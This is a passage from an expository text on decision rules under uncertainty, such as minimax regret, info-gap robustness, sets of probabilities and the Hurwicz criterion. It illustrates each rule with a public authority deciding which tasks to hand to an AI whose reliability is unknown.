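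Manski (2023), in *Credible Social Planning Under Uncertainty*, calls an act uniformly near-optimal if its largest regret is small, because it is never far from the best choice. He notes that maximin and minimax regret agree if the best available payoff is the same in every state. Otherwise they can differ, even with only two options. Suppose a planner knows only that option A will pay between L_A and U_A and option B between L_B and U_B, and that the ranges overlap. Maximin picks the option with the higher lower limit. A's regret is largest when A pays L_A and B would have paid U_B, so its largest regret is U_B − L_A. Similarly, B's largest regret is U_A − L_B. Minimax regret therefore picks A if L_A + U_A is greater than L_B + U_B, which is when A's range has the higher midpoint.

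A planner who can split the work can reduce the largest regret further. Manski shows that minimax regret then gives B the share (U_B − L_A) / [(U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B)] and A the rest. Permit summaries have a payoff between −1 and 4 million if the AI writes them and zero if people do, so the AI's share is 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. If the AI is reliable, the authority misses out on a fifth of the 4 million, or 0.8 million. If it makes hidden errors, the authority loses four-fifths of 1 million, also 0.8 million. The largest regret would be 1 million if the authority handed over all the summaries and 4 million if it handed over none. The calculation assumes that payoffs rise in proportion to the share, which is plausible for thousands of permits but not for a single capacity plan.

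Hu and colleagues reach a very similar formula for their headquarters. Its manager knows how productive the project is but may also enjoy running a large one. Let K be the whole budget, α the largest possible profit per dollar invested and β the largest loss per dollar that a manager's taste for size could cause. If headquarters caps spending at k, it could miss a profit of up to α(K − k) on a good project or lose up to βk on a bad one. The first figure falls as the cap rises and the second grows, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

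k = αK / (α + β).

With a budget of 30 million, a possible profit of 50 cents per dollar and a possible loss of the whole dollar, the cap and the largest regret are both 10 million. Unlimited spending could cost 30 million, and forbidding investment could cost 15 million. Hu and colleagues also let headquarters pay the manager for spending less, which helps only if the manager's private benefit from size is fairly weak. In one of their examples, these payments raise the cap from 50% to about 65% of the budget and cut the largest regret from 50% to about 35%.

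Minimax regret may also do better than worst-case cost on average. Anderson and Zachary simulated choices among three options in two equally likely scenarios, with all six costs drawn at random between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.3286 under minimax regret and 0.3429 under minimax cost, which is maximin applied to costs. A planner who knew the scenarios were equally likely and minimised expected cost would average 0.325, only slightly less than under minimax regret, which ignores the probabilities. The test favours minimax regret, though, because neither scenario is rarer or more dangerous than the other, whereas the authority's worst losses are all in one column.

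### How a rejected task changes the choice

Suppose the law now bars AI from switching the grid, a task the authority was not going to delegate anyway. The best payoff with reliable AI falls from 20 to 12 million, so every regret in that column falls by 8 million. The largest regret for flood forecasts drops from 13 to 5 million, but the capacity plan's stays at 10 million because it comes from the hidden-errors column. Flood forecasts therefore replace the capacity plan in first place, although nothing about either task has changed.

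This is called menu dependence, and expected value and maximin avoid it because they score each act independently of the other acts available. Minimax regret violates the principle economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In 1954 the statistician Herman Chernoff thought this violation was a serious defect.

Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, give an example of a delivery robot that has fallen down some stairs with 1,000 cupcakes. Either one cake is broken, which the client will accept, or ten are. Carrying on is worth 10,000 if one cake is broken and −10,000 if ten are. Stopping to check is worth 5,001 or −4,999, and going back for new cakes is worth 0 either way. Checking has the smallest worst-case regret, at 4,999. Halpern and Leung then add an option worth 20,000 or −20,000. This option is not chosen,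 because its worst-case regret is 20,000, but it raises the worst-case regret of checking to 14,999. The figure for carrying on stays at 10,000, so the robot should now carry on.

The choice can depend on how large a rejected option's payoff is, as well as on whether that option is in the table. In the authority's table, the capacity plan goes first only if grid switching would earn more than 17 million with reliable AI, and below that figure flood forecasts go first. A company selling capacity-planning software would gain from a brochure that exaggerated the payoff from grid switching, even if everyone agreed that grid switching was too dangerous to buy.

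A vendor who wants to sell grid switching itself could add a new proposal, Task E, in which AI runs the region's whole energy market. Its payoffs are 60 million if the AI is reliable and −40 million in both other states. The largest regrets under the three menus are:

| | All five options | Grid switching barred | Task E added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: permit summaries | 16 | 8 | 56 |
| B: flood forecasts | 13 | **5** | 53 |
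| C: capacity plan | **10** | 10 | 48 |
| D: grid switching | 40 | not available | **40** |
| E: energy market | not offered | not offered | 43 |
| Delegate nothing | 20 | 12 | 60 |

Adding Task E moves grid switching from last place to first without changing any of grid switching's payoffs. The authority would then choose grid switching, which could lose it 40 million a year, because someone had proposed an even riskier task.

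Anderson and Zachary prove that this trick works for any option that is strictly best in at least one scenario. The new option must be extremely good in that scenario and as bad as the worst existing result in all the others. Adding it raises every existing option's regret in that scenario, but the favoured option's stays lowest because it was already the best of them there. If the new option is good enough, the favoured option's regret in that scenario exceeds its regret in any other, so its worst regret is lower than any other existing option's. The new option doesn't win, because it does so badly in the other scenarios.

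Opponents of delegation could use the same method by proposing a financial contract that pays the authority 40 million if the AI makes hidden errors and costs it 40 million otherwise. The largest regret would then be 40 million for delegating nothing and 41 million for delegating permit summaries, so every task would stay with people.

The decoy effect is a marketing trick in which a shop makes one product look good by placing a plainly worse version beside it. *Maximin Safety* (2015) explains that this cannot work on minimax regret, because adding an option that is never strictly best in any state leaves the other options' regrets unchanged. The vendor could not have promoted flood forecasts by putting the older, dominated forecasting system back on the list. To change the choice, the vendor would have to claim that a new option beats every other option in at least one state, and the authority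 can ask for evidence of that claim.

### What follows for any rule based on regret

Replacing the largest regret with another formula can remove the menu dependence, but Anderson and Zachary prove that the resulting rule must be equivalent to minimising expected cost for some set of probabilities. Their proof covers rules that combine the regrets from all the scenarios into one score, which changes continuously and never improves when a regret grows. It also requires that there are at least three options and that a change in one never affects the ranking of the other two.

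The proof starts by changing the best option's payoff in one scenario, which raises or lowers the regrets of the other two options by the same amount. The ranking of those two must not change, so adding the same amount to both sets of regrets can never affect it. If a planner will accept 2 million more regret in one scenario to avoid 1 million in another, they must therefore accept that trade at every level of regret. Sets of regrets that the planner ranks equally then lie on flat, parallel surfaces. A score with that shape is a weighted sum, and weights that are not negative and add up to one behave like probabilities. The previous section showed that minimising expected regret is the same as maximising expected value, so a planner who insists on both regret and a fixed ranking has to use probabilities.

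Comparisons between pairs can also run in a circle. Anderson and Zachary give an example, and the following invented one has the same pattern. Three companies offer AI systems for one job:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| System Y | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| System Z | 1 | 3 | 0 |

If only X and Y are available, choosing X could leave the buyer up to 3 short, in state 1, while choosing Y could leave it at most 2 short, in state 3. A buyer using minimax regret therefore chooses Y over X. By the same reasoning, it chooses Z over Y and X over Z. If the buyer compares two systems, then compares the winner with the third, the choice of the first pair determines the final winner. If the buyer compares all three at once, each has a largest regret of 3, so they tie.

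The authority's table contains no circle, but the winner depends on which options are included. The capacity plan ranks first among all five, even though it loses to both permit summaries and flood forecasts when compared with each alone. Grid switching keeps the capacity plan first by raising the regrets of the more cautious tasks.

Minimax regret can pick an option that no scenario probabilities could justify. Anderson and Zachary show this with an example, in answer to people who defend the rule as a rough substitute for giving all scenarios equal probabilities. Three options have costs of (4, 3, 3), (0, 5, 2) and (5, 0, 0) in three scenarios. The lowest cost in each scenario is zero, so the costs are also the regrets, and minimax regret picks the first option, whose largest regret is 4. The first option's expected cost is no higher than the third's only if the first scenario has a probability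 of at least 75%. But then the second option's expected cost is at most 1.25, and the first option's is at least 3.

Tossing a coin between the second and third options gives expected costs of 2.5, 2.5 and 1, which beats the first option in every scenario. If the planner may toss the coin, minimax regret picks the toss over all three options, which removes the problem. Anderson and Zachary cite a result that a minimax choice also minimises expected cost for some set of weights if the options form a continuous range and the costs or regrets are convex. An authority comes close to meeting these conditions if it can divide a task between people and AI, but not if it must pick a single task. Even so, the capacity plan in the authority's table has the highest expected value for some probabilities.

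Minimax regret has a different weakness when the choices are continuous. Anderson and Zachary prove that if a planner is choosing n amounts, such as the capacities of n power lines, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the minimax-regret answer, however many the planner has studied. They assume that there is a single best answer and that, in each scenario, mixing two plans never gives a larger regret than the worse of the two. At the best answer, several scenarios tie for the largest regret. Each rules out some changes to the plan because those changes would increase regret in that scenario. With n amounts to choose, no more than n + 1 scenarios are needed to rule out every change.

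With one amount to choose, two scenarios are enough to determine it, because one limits it from above and the other from below. In the permit example, the reliable-AI and hidden-errors states fix the AI's share at 80%. The payoff with visible errors could be anything from −1 to 4 million without changing the answer. The theorem doesn't cover the full table, which has only separate options, but all five of the largest regrets there also come from the reliable-AI or hidden-errors columns. The authority could misjudge the visible errors, which it will learn most about from experience, and still make the same choice.

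Anderson and Zachary conclude that minimax regret often replaces an arbitrary choice of probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few extreme scenarios. In a British electricity plan they examined, two of 19 scenarios determined the answer. As a partial remedy, they suggest grouping scenarios around a few core ones and requiring each extreme scenario to be less likely than its core. The planner then minimises the largest expected regret possible under probabilities that meet those limits. If the regrets are strictly convex, at most n + 1 groups determine the result, but each group can contribute several scenarios.

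### Axioms for minimax regret

The failures described so far count against minimax regret only if some other rule without probabilities avoids them at a lower price. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, began the study of this question by comparing the axioms behind different rules. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, set out a version of his axioms that shows the trade clearly. Maximin and minimax regret share six of them:

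- **Ordering.** The planner can rank all the acts on a menu without going in circles.
- **Symmetry.** The names of the acts and states make no difference.
- **Domination.** An act that is better in every state ranks higher.
- **Convexity.** If the planner ranks two acts equally, tossing a coin between them is at least as good.
- **Continuity.** Tiny changes in payoffs do not cause sudden reversals.
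- **Column duplication.** Splitting a state into two states with the same payoffs changes nothing.

A loss that occurs in one state whatever the planner does, such as the 100 million in lost taxes, can change the choice under maximin but not under minimax regret. Adding an option can change how minimax regret ranks two others, which cannot happen under maximin. *Maximin Safety* proposes a third rule, which compares each payoff with the worst one available in the same state, rather than the best. Puppe and Schlag call this rule maximin joy.

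| | Ignores any added option | Ignores an added option that is never strictly best | Ignores gains and losses common to all acts in a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | yes | yes | yes |
| Maximin | yes | yes | no |
| Minimax regret | no | yes | yes |
| Maximin joy | no | no | yes |

Only expected value has a "yes" in every column, but it needs probabilities. Puppe and Schlag prove that, given the six shared axioms, minimax regret is the only rule that satisfies precise versions of the properties in the last two columns. Maximin is the only one that satisfies the property in the first column and a weaker version of the one in the last, covering gains and losses that are the same in every state. The proofs require the possible payoffs in different states to overlap. The authority's table narrowly fails this requirement, because its payoffs are zero or higher with reliable AI and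 zero or lower with hidden errors. An insurance policy that could turn a hidden error into a small gain would create the overlap.

Stoye's *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (2011) treats menu dependence as a sign of ambiguity. On this view, if a planner's choice between two tasks depends on whether a third is available, the choice isn't based on a single set of probabilities. Anderson and Zachary count eight axioms in Stoye's system that together imply minimax regret, including two weak forms of menu independence. One applies when every existing option has a certain outcome, and the other when the new option is never better than all the existing ones. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) keeps the second and adds a sure-thing principle for data, so that the plan a chooser makes for each possible finding is still preferred when that finding arrives.

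These theorems show that minimax regret is not an arbitrary rule, but they support it only for a planner who accepts symmetry. Under symmetry, the −40 million for grid switching counts the same whether everyone thinks the state that produces it is likely or very unlikely. An authority that is confident the chance of hidden errors is below 20% should not accept symmetry.

Such an authority can instead minimise its largest expected regret across the sets of probabilities it takes seriously. If these are the four rows of probabilities from the previous section, one from each engineer, the largest expected regrets are 13.0 million for permit summaries, 10.6 million for flood forecasts, 7.05 million for the capacity plan, 23.3 million for grid switching and 16.45 million for delegating nothing, so the capacity plan is again the best choice. The choice still depends on the menu, however. If the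 law bars grid switching, the figures become 4.2 million for flood forecasts and 5.3 million for the capacity plan, so flood forecasts go first.

Halpern and Leung give each set of probabilities a weight between 0 and 1, and the planner multiplies the expected regrets under that set by its weight. If the authority gives the most pessimistic engineer a weight of 0.5 and the others 1, the capacity plan beats flood forecasts even with grid switching barred, with a worst weighted regret of 3.35 million against 4.2 million. The planner can also set the weights from data, by giving the best predictor 1 and weighting every set in proportion to the probability it gave to what was then observed. As observations accumulate, the weights on poor predictors shrink towards zero and the rule gradually becomes expected value. Halpern and Leung warn that this works only if the process behind the data is stable.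 An AI vendor that replaces its model every few months breaks that condition.

### Which defences work

In response to critics of menu dependence, Manski argues that breaking an axiom matters only if it makes the planner's result worse. Axioms such as the independence of irrelevant alternatives require an actual choice to be consistent with choices from imaginary menus, but a planner wants a good result from the menu that exists. He also points out that when minimax regret picks a unique act, that act is never dominated.

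He also thinks distance from the best choice is the right measure because it reflects both how often errors happen and how serious they are. When a planner uses a trial to choose between two treatments, the regret in each state is the probability of picking the worse one multiplied by the loss from doing so. Manski applies this to an early trial of a pair of drugs for severe COVID-19. Within 28 days, 19 of the 99 patients who received the drugs died, compared with 25 of the 100 who received only standard care. The doctors who ran the trial reported no benefit because the difference was not statistically significant. Manski and a colleague calculated that choosing the treatment with the better results has a much smaller maximum regret than waiting for significance. An authority that tests AI against its staff on randomly divided work could likewise choose whichever does better. If it requires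 statistical significance before it delegates, it treats a missed gain as less serious than an equal loss.

Manski's defence against the charge of irrationality works, at least when the menu changes for a real reason. An authority that picks flood forecasts might miss out on 13 million a year if the law allows AI to switch the grid, but at most 5 million if the law forbids it. A planner who cares about missed opportunities has good reason to respond to that change.

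His defence does not help with the scheming vendor, who changes the actual menu. After Task E arrives, grid switching is still undominated, so it passes Manski's test even though the vendor has led the authority to its most dangerous option. The test is also weaker than it sounds. In the example with costs of (4, 3, 3), no single option dominated the winner, but a coin toss between the other two did.

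Anderson and Zachary suggest measuring regret from the median payoff in each state instead of the best, because one extreme proposal moves a median much less. In the authority's table, the medians are 7, 2 and −4 million. Flood forecasts match or beat all three, so they go first. They stay first after the vendor adds Task E. But if the vendor adds two proposals with Task E's payoffs, the medians move to 12, 0 and −10 million, and the capacity plan goes first instead. Median regret therefore makes manipulation harder without preventing it. It also makes the choice depend on how many versions of a proposal are on the list, which seems even less relevant than the best payoff. Measuring from the average is no better, since Anderson and Zachary's method of manipulation works on that too.

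Fixing the menu in advance is more effective. The authority could publish its list of tasks before inviting bids, admit only those it could lawfully carry out and pay for, and get the payoffs from someone with nothing to sell. This would keep Task E off the list. It stops latecomers from manipulating the choice, but the authority must still decide what belongs on the list, and whoever writes it has some of the power that the vendor had.

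The authority can limit that power by repeating the calculation with each rejected option removed in turn. The capacity plan still goes first after removing any one of permit summaries, flood forecasts or the option to delegate nothing. Only removing grid switching changes the result. The choice between the capacity plan and flood forecasts therefore depends on whether grid switching is a real option and whether it would earn more than 17 million a year with reliable AI. Lawyers and grid engineers can investigate both questions without estimating how often the AI will fail.

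## Robustness: doing well enough when the estimates are wrong

A planner who distrusts every estimate may settle for a task that would earn an acceptable amount even if the estimates were badly wrong. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) calls this robust satisficing. The planner decides what result would be good enough, then looks for the option that produces it under the widest range of circumstances.

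Writers on decision-making use "robust" to mean at least four things: a limit on losses, tolerance of error in an estimate, good results across a set of probabilities, and a compromise between the worst and best cases. These meanings can favour different tasks, so an authority whose consultant recommends a "robust" option should ask which one the consultant means.

### A limit on losses

A floor is the simplest kind of robustness. The authority sets the largest loss it will accept in any state and rejects every option that could lose more. With a limit of 5 million a year, it can choose permit summaries, flood forecasts or delegating nothing. With a limit of 2 million, only permit summaries and delegating nothing remain. The capacity plan is acceptable only if the limit is at least 10 million, and grid switching only if it is at least 40 million.

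The floor does not rank the options that pass, so the authority needs another rule to choose among them, such as picking the one with the highest expected value. If the chances of reliable AI, visible errors and hidden errors are 60%, 25% and 15%, the authority would choose flood forecasts under a limit of 5 million, worth an average of 4.35 million a year. Without the limit, it would choose the capacity plan, worth an average of 6.2 million, so the limit costs an average of 1.85 million a year.

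Unlike maximin, a floor lets the authority accept a small loss for a large gain, but it still ignores probabilities. The 5 million limit would exclude a task with a one-in-a-billion chance of losing 6 million but allow one with a 90% chance of losing 4 million.

The limit is easiest to defend if it comes from outside the analysis. Ben-Haim (2010) gives the examples of a break-even return required by an investment policy and a minimum demanded by law or stakeholders. The authority's limit might be 5 million because it has a reserve of that size and cannot borrow. If it has no such constraint, it can at least check whether its answer depends on the exact figure. Any limit from 4 million up to just under 10 million allows the same options, but lowering it from 4 million to 3.9 million rules out flood forecasts.

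A planner could also set the limit on regret, but Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, think an absolute limit suits catastrophes better. A runaway greenhouse effect that made the planet uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it, although nobody's choice would then have caused any regret. However, an absolute limit can rule out every option when a loss is unavoidable. This would happen if the authority applied its 5 million limit to its whole annual balance and good AI would cost it 100 million in taxes whatever it did.

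### Tolerance to error

Info-gap decision theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, measures how wrong an estimate can be before an option stops being good enough. The planner starts with a best estimate ũ of some unknown quantity u. Around it is a family of sets U(α, ũ), which grow as the margin of error α grows. The planner also chooses a required reward r. If R(q, u) is the reward from act q, its robustness is

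the largest α for which R(q, u) ≥ r for every u in U(α, ũ).

The calculation needs no probabilities for the values of u. It needs only the estimate, the shape of the sets and the required reward.

To apply this to the authority, suppose for simplicity that the AI is either reliable or makes hidden errors. The unknown quantity is h, the chance of hidden errors. The best estimate is zero, and the sets contain every chance from zero to α. Permit summaries then earn an average of 4(1 − h) − h, or 4 − 5h, so they meet a required gain of r if h is at most (4 − r)/5. The other tasks work the same way. The table gives the largest chance of hidden errors at which each task still meets the requirement:

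| Required average gain | A: permit summaries | B: flood forecasts | C: capacity plan | D: grid switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0.80** | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.36 | **0.41** | 0.28 |
| 8 | never | never | 0.18 | **0.20** |

An authority that only wants to break even has no reason to delegate, because delegating nothing meets a requirement of zero whatever the AI is like. For a positive requirement below 1.5 million, permit summaries have the highest tolerance. Flood forecasts have the highest tolerance from 1.5 million to 2 million, the capacity plan from 2 million to about 7.4 million, and grid switching above that.

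Every task's tolerance shrinks as the required gain rises. If the authority demands the full 12 million that the capacity plan would earn with reliable AI, the plan's tolerance is zero. A planner therefore learns more from a curve showing tolerance at every required gain than from a single row of the table.

The table measures average gains, which can hide large losses. Grid switching still meets a required average gain of 8 million with a 20% chance of hidden errors, but those errors would lose 40 million a year. An authority that could not survive such a loss would also need to set a limit on the worst-case loss.

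Ben-Haim also defines opportuneness, which measures how wrong the estimate must be for an unexpectedly good result to become possible. Suppose the authority estimates h at 30% and would regard an average gain of 8 million as a windfall. Grid switching would reach that gain if h were actually 20%, an error of 10 percentage points. The capacity plan would need an error of about 12 points, so grid switching is slightly more opportune.

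*Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds* (Troffaes and Gosling, 2011) applies info-gap theory to customs inspections. An inspector must decide how many of 250 imported animals to test without knowing the infection rate. Missing an infected animal costs 10 million units, destroying the herd after a positive test costs 100,000, and testing costs rise steeply with the number of animals. If the inspector can accept an expected cost of 3 million, testing ten animals keeps the cost within that limit over the widest range of infection rates, up to about 0.15%. Perhaps surprisingly, a stricter limit of 500,000 leads to less testing. The inspector should then test only two animals, which keeps the expected cost within the limit for infection rates up to about 0.02%.

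### The dispute over info-gap theory

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has been info-gap theory's most persistent critic. He argues, among other things, that the theory is a version of maximin, although its proponents present it as radically new. He proves this in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (2007) by turning the choice into a game. The planner names a task and a margin of error, and then nature picks the worst value within that margin. The planner's score is the margin if the task still meets the requirement, and zero if it does not. With a required gain of 3 million, the best score the planner can guarantee is about 0.41, by naming the capacity plan and that margin. Maximin in this game always picks the task with the greatest tolerance.

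Ben-Haim replies that the two methods can lead to different decisions. Suppose the authority's engineers think the chance of hidden errors could be anything up to 48%. At 48%, flood forecasts earn an average of 1.72 million, permit summaries 1.6 million and the capacity plan 1.44 million, so maximin picks flood forecasts. But if the authority needs 3 million, none of these tasks can guarantee it. Ben-Haim would choose the capacity plan, because it earns at least 3 million for chances up to 41%, compared with 36% for flood forecasts.

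Sniedovich and Ben-Haim are both right about the mathematics. Sniedovich's game applies maximin to the margin of error, while the engineers' calculation applies it to money. Ben-Haim accepts that an observer can always describe a robust satisficer as someone who uses maximin and believes in a suitably chosen range of error, but he objects that real planners can't adjust their beliefs to make the guaranteed result acceptable. Whether this makes info-gap theory new matters to its reputation, but not to the authority's decision about whether to use it.

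Sniedovich's other, more serious charge is that info-gap analysis begins at the best estimate and stops at the first value that makes the task fail. Under severe uncertainty, the estimate may be a wild guess, and there is no reason to think the truth lies near it. Sniedovich proves that adding more distant possibilities doesn't change the result. In *Review 2-2022*, Sniedovich (2022) says the theory reinvents the "radius of stability", a measure from the 1960s that engineers use for small disturbances around a known value.

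The most robust choice can depend heavily on the estimates. In one example, an investor divides money between two securities and requires a return of 10. If the estimated returns are 16 and 14, the most robust choice is to put 60% in the first security. If both estimates are 20, the most robust share is 50%. As the estimates move from 10 and 20 to 20 and 10, that share rises from zero to 100%.

Ben-Haim replies that the sets usually expand without limit, so the analysis is not confined to small errors. It measures how wrong the best guess can be and does not assume the guess is right. He concedes that changing the guess usually changes the decision. His reply does not fully answer the criticism, because the calculation still ends at the first failure, even if the sets can expand without limit.

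The criticism matters little in the authority's simplified case. Every task earns less as hidden errors become more likely, so a task with a tolerance of 41% succeeds whenever one with a tolerance of 36% does. It is therefore at least as likely to succeed, whatever the probabilities of the different values of h. Ben-Haim calls such results proxy theorems, because they let robustness stand in for an unknown probability of success. They hold only under particular conditions.

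With more than one unknown, the starting estimate can determine which task is most robust. Suppose the required gain is 2.5 million. If the authority's starting guess is that the AI is reliable, the capacity plan is the most robust, meeting the requirement with up to a 43% chance of hidden errors. If the starting guess is that the AI makes visible errors, only flood forecasts meet the requirement, and only with up to a 7% chance of hidden errors. An authority that cannot choose between these guesses should try both, along with others far from either. This amounts to exploring the whole range of possibilities, as Sniedovich recommends.

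### Sets of probabilities

A planner who can't justify one set of probabilities may be able to justify a range of them. *Gamma-maximin* ranks each act by its lowest expected value over that range. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) illustrates the rule with a coin whose chance of heads is either 28% or 70%. The lowest expected value is −0.44 for a bet that wins 1 on heads and loses 1 on tails, and −0.40 for the opposite bet. Someone using this rule would refuse both, although anyone with a single probability for heads would expect to at least break even on one of them.

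The authority could take its range from the four engineers in the section on expected value, who put the chance of hidden errors at 5%, 15%, 30% and 50%. The table below starts with the most optimistic engineer and adds the others one at a time. The last row covers every possible set of probabilities.

| Probabilities the authority allows | Lowest expected value: A | B | C | D | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
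| Most optimistic engineer only | 3.45 | 5.85 | 9.4 | **12.8** | Grid switching |
| Two most optimistic | 2.75 | 4.35 | **6.2** | 4.0 | Capacity plan |
| Three most optimistic | 1.8 | **2.3** | 1.9 | −7.8 | Flood forecasts |
| All four | **0.9** | 0.3 | −2.0 | −18.4 | Permit summaries |
| Every possible set | −1 | −4 | −10 | −40 | Delegate nothing |

Anderson and Zachary use the same idea to connect expected value with worst-case planning. In their version of robust optimisation, the planner picks the act x that minimises

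max over P in 𝒫 of E_P[f(x)],

where 𝒫 is the set of probabilities the planner allows, f(x) is the cost or regret of x, and E_P is its average under P. If 𝒫 contains a single set of probabilities, this is ordinary expected cost. If it contains every possible set, it is the pure worst case.

The planner can build 𝒫 from simple statements. Suppose everyone at the authority agrees that the AI has at least a 50% chance of being reliable and that hidden errors are no more likely than visible ones. The worst probabilities these statements allow are 50% for reliable, 25% for visible errors and 25% for hidden errors. The lowest expected values are then 2.25 million for permit summaries, 3.25 million for flood forecasts, 4 million for the capacity plan and −2 million for grid switching. The capacity plan goes first because its lowest expected value is the highest of the four, and nobody has to agree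 on an exact probability to reach that result. Anderson and Zachary show that a planner can handle such limits with standard optimisation methods even when there are many scenarios.

Troffaes and Gosling prove that info-gap theory is closely related to this approach. Under fairly general conditions, every info-gap solution is "maximal" for a suitable set of probabilities, meaning that no other option has a better expected result under all of them. For example, with a required gain of 3 million, the capacity plan has the highest tolerance, 41%. It also has the highest guaranteed average if the authority treats any chance of hidden errors from zero to 41% as possible.

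Mogensen and Thorstad object that gamma-maximin gives extreme probabilities too much power. Among the four engineers, the most pessimistic alone decides that permit summaries go first. If that engineer retires, flood forecasts go first instead. A rule that instead permits any task with the highest expected value under at least one set of probabilities would permit all four, because each engineer's numbers favour a different task. A stricter rule that requires a task to be best under every set would permit none of them.

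### The Hurwicz criterion

Ranking tasks by their worst results ignores everything that could go well. The Hurwicz criterion, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, gives each act the score

w × (worst payoff) + (1 − w) × (best payoff),

where w is a weight between 0 and 1 that reflects how pessimistic the planner is. At w = 1 the rule is maximin, and at w = 0 it considers only the best case.

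For the authority, grid switching goes first when w is below 0.21, the capacity plan from 0.21 to 0.45, flood forecasts from 0.45 to 0.50 and permit summaries from 0.50 to 0.80. Above 0.80, the authority should delegate nothing. When w is 0.3, for instance, the capacity plan scores 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 12 = 5.4, compared with 3.7 for flood forecasts and 2 for grid switching.

Because all four tasks do best with reliable AI and worst with hidden errors, the same scores would result from giving hidden errors a probability of w, reliable AI a probability of 1 − w and visible errors a probability of zero. A planner who chooses a weight of 0.5 as a moderate compromise is acting as if hidden errors had a 50% chance of occurring and visible errors were impossible.

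The rule can also lead to poor choices because it ignores the middle state. At a weight of 0.4, the capacity plan scores 3.2 and flood forecasts score 2.6. If the capacity plan's payoff in the middle state, visible errors, fell from 2 million to −9 million, the scores would stay the same, even though flood forecasts would earn 12 million more than the plan in that state. Mogensen and Thorstad make the same complaint about a version of the rule that combines the lowest and highest expected values over a set of probabilities. In their example, two tax policies do about equally well if markets work as textbooks assume and about equally badly if markets fail completely. One policy does much better in between, but the rule could still rank the other higher because of a slight advantage at the extremes.

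### Robust decision making

The methods described so far are ways to choose from a fixed list of options. *Robust decision making*, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation, is a procedure for improving the list. Analysts propose strategies and run each one through a computer model of many possible futures. They then look for the conditions that make a strategy fail, revise the strategy and run the model again.

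Mogensen and Thorstad describe how Robalino and Lempert used the method in 2000 to compare a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-saving technology and a combination of the two. Robalino and Lempert's model simulated many different energy users, whose choices affected the economy and one another. Some inputs were well known, such as the concentration of carbon dioxide before industrialisation, but for others the researchers had only a plausible range. A search algorithm selected 1,611 combinations of inputs to represent the possibilities, and the researchers then varied the five inputs that mattered most to the decision.

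Robalino and Lempert measured each policy's regret in every scenario. The combined policy could do better than the tax alone if energy users' preferences differed and if either the technology became much cheaper at scale or people learned about its benefits as they adopted it. They also worked out which probabilities of severe climate damage and of these market effects would favour each policy. The last step in such a study is to search the remaining possibilities for cases that contradict the recommendation.

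The authority could use the procedure to find out why the capacity plan fails its 5 million loss limit. Suppose the simulations show that most of the damage comes from building everything in the plan before anyone finds the mistake. The authority could then propose a staged version that commits it only to the first few projects, an option that the rules for choosing among the original five could not have produced. If the staged version earned 10 million with reliable AI, 2 million with visible errors and −5 million with hidden ones, it would just meet the limit. With probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15%, its expected value would be 5.75 million, higher than that of flood forecasts. In the simplified info-gap case, it would still achieve the required gain of 3 million with up to a 47% chance of hidden errors, compared with 41% for the original plan.

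There is little direct evidence that the procedure leads to better long-term decisions. Existing studies examine how people use and perceive its tools, and Mogensen and Thorstad point out that the consequences of long-term policies have not yet occurred. An authority could test the procedure sooner on permit summaries, where results are available within months.

### Judgements about thresholds

RAND's researchers usually call a strategy robust if its regret is small across a wide range of futures. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed threshold, because a regret threshold brings back menu dependence. They also explain why a planner might count the cases where an option is good enough rather than those where it is best.

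Martin Starr's domain criterion chooses the act that has the highest expected value under the largest share of possible sets of probabilities. If the authority gives equal weight to every possible set of probabilities for its three states, permit summaries come out best in 31% of them, the capacity plan in 29%, flood forecasts in 25%, grid switching in 9% and delegating nothing in 7%. But if a vendor offers two nearly identical systems for permit summaries, they could split that 31% as similar candidates split a vote, and the capacity plan would win.

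Robust satisficing works like approval voting, in which each voter can support every acceptable candidate. If acceptable means an average gain of at least 3 million, the capacity plan gets 36.8% approval, flood forecasts 36.4%, grid switching 17% and permit summaries 10%. Adding a second permit system leaves these figures unchanged. The authority should not give much weight to the capacity plan's 0.4-point lead, because a small change in the threshold would reverse it.

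Counting votes requires a way to measure how many sets of probabilities favour each act, and weighting the sets equally looks very much like assigning them probabilities. If it is, the planner has chosen probabilities after setting out to avoid doing so. Averaging the sets with these weights would give each of the authority's three states a one-third chance, and flood forecasts would then have the highest expected value, 2 million.

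Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a possible defence. If the evidence is too vague to support any single set of probabilities, none of the voters is the correct one, so measuring how many there are does not give the probability that one of them is right. They admit that this is less convincing when analysts count possible futures, because exactly one future will happen. The defence is also hard to reconcile with the field's habit of calling probabilities "unknown", which implies that there are correct ones to discover. In a simulation study, the success rate also depends on which futures the analysts choose to run. If they include twice as many with hidden errors, every task that fails under hidden errors will look less robust.

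Robustness therefore still requires judgement, but it can replace a hard judgement with an easier one. An authority with a fixed reserve has a much better idea of how much it can afford to lose than of how often an AI will fail. Without such a constraint, a threshold can be as arbitrary as a probability, and a planner could justify almost any task by adjusting the required gain.

Ben-Haim acknowledges that planners must still decide "how robust is robust enough?" The answer depends on how likely large errors are, so planners still have to judge probabilities, though less precisely. In the earlier sensitivity test, which held the chance of visible errors at 25%, a planner maximising expected value had to find out whether the chance of hidden errors was above or below 9%. A planner who needs only an average gain of 3 million can choose the capacity plan without finding this out, because the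 plan meets that requirement until the chance of hidden errors reaches about 30%. However, the authority may then miss out on the larger gains from grid switching.

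## Choosing several tasks and the order of handover

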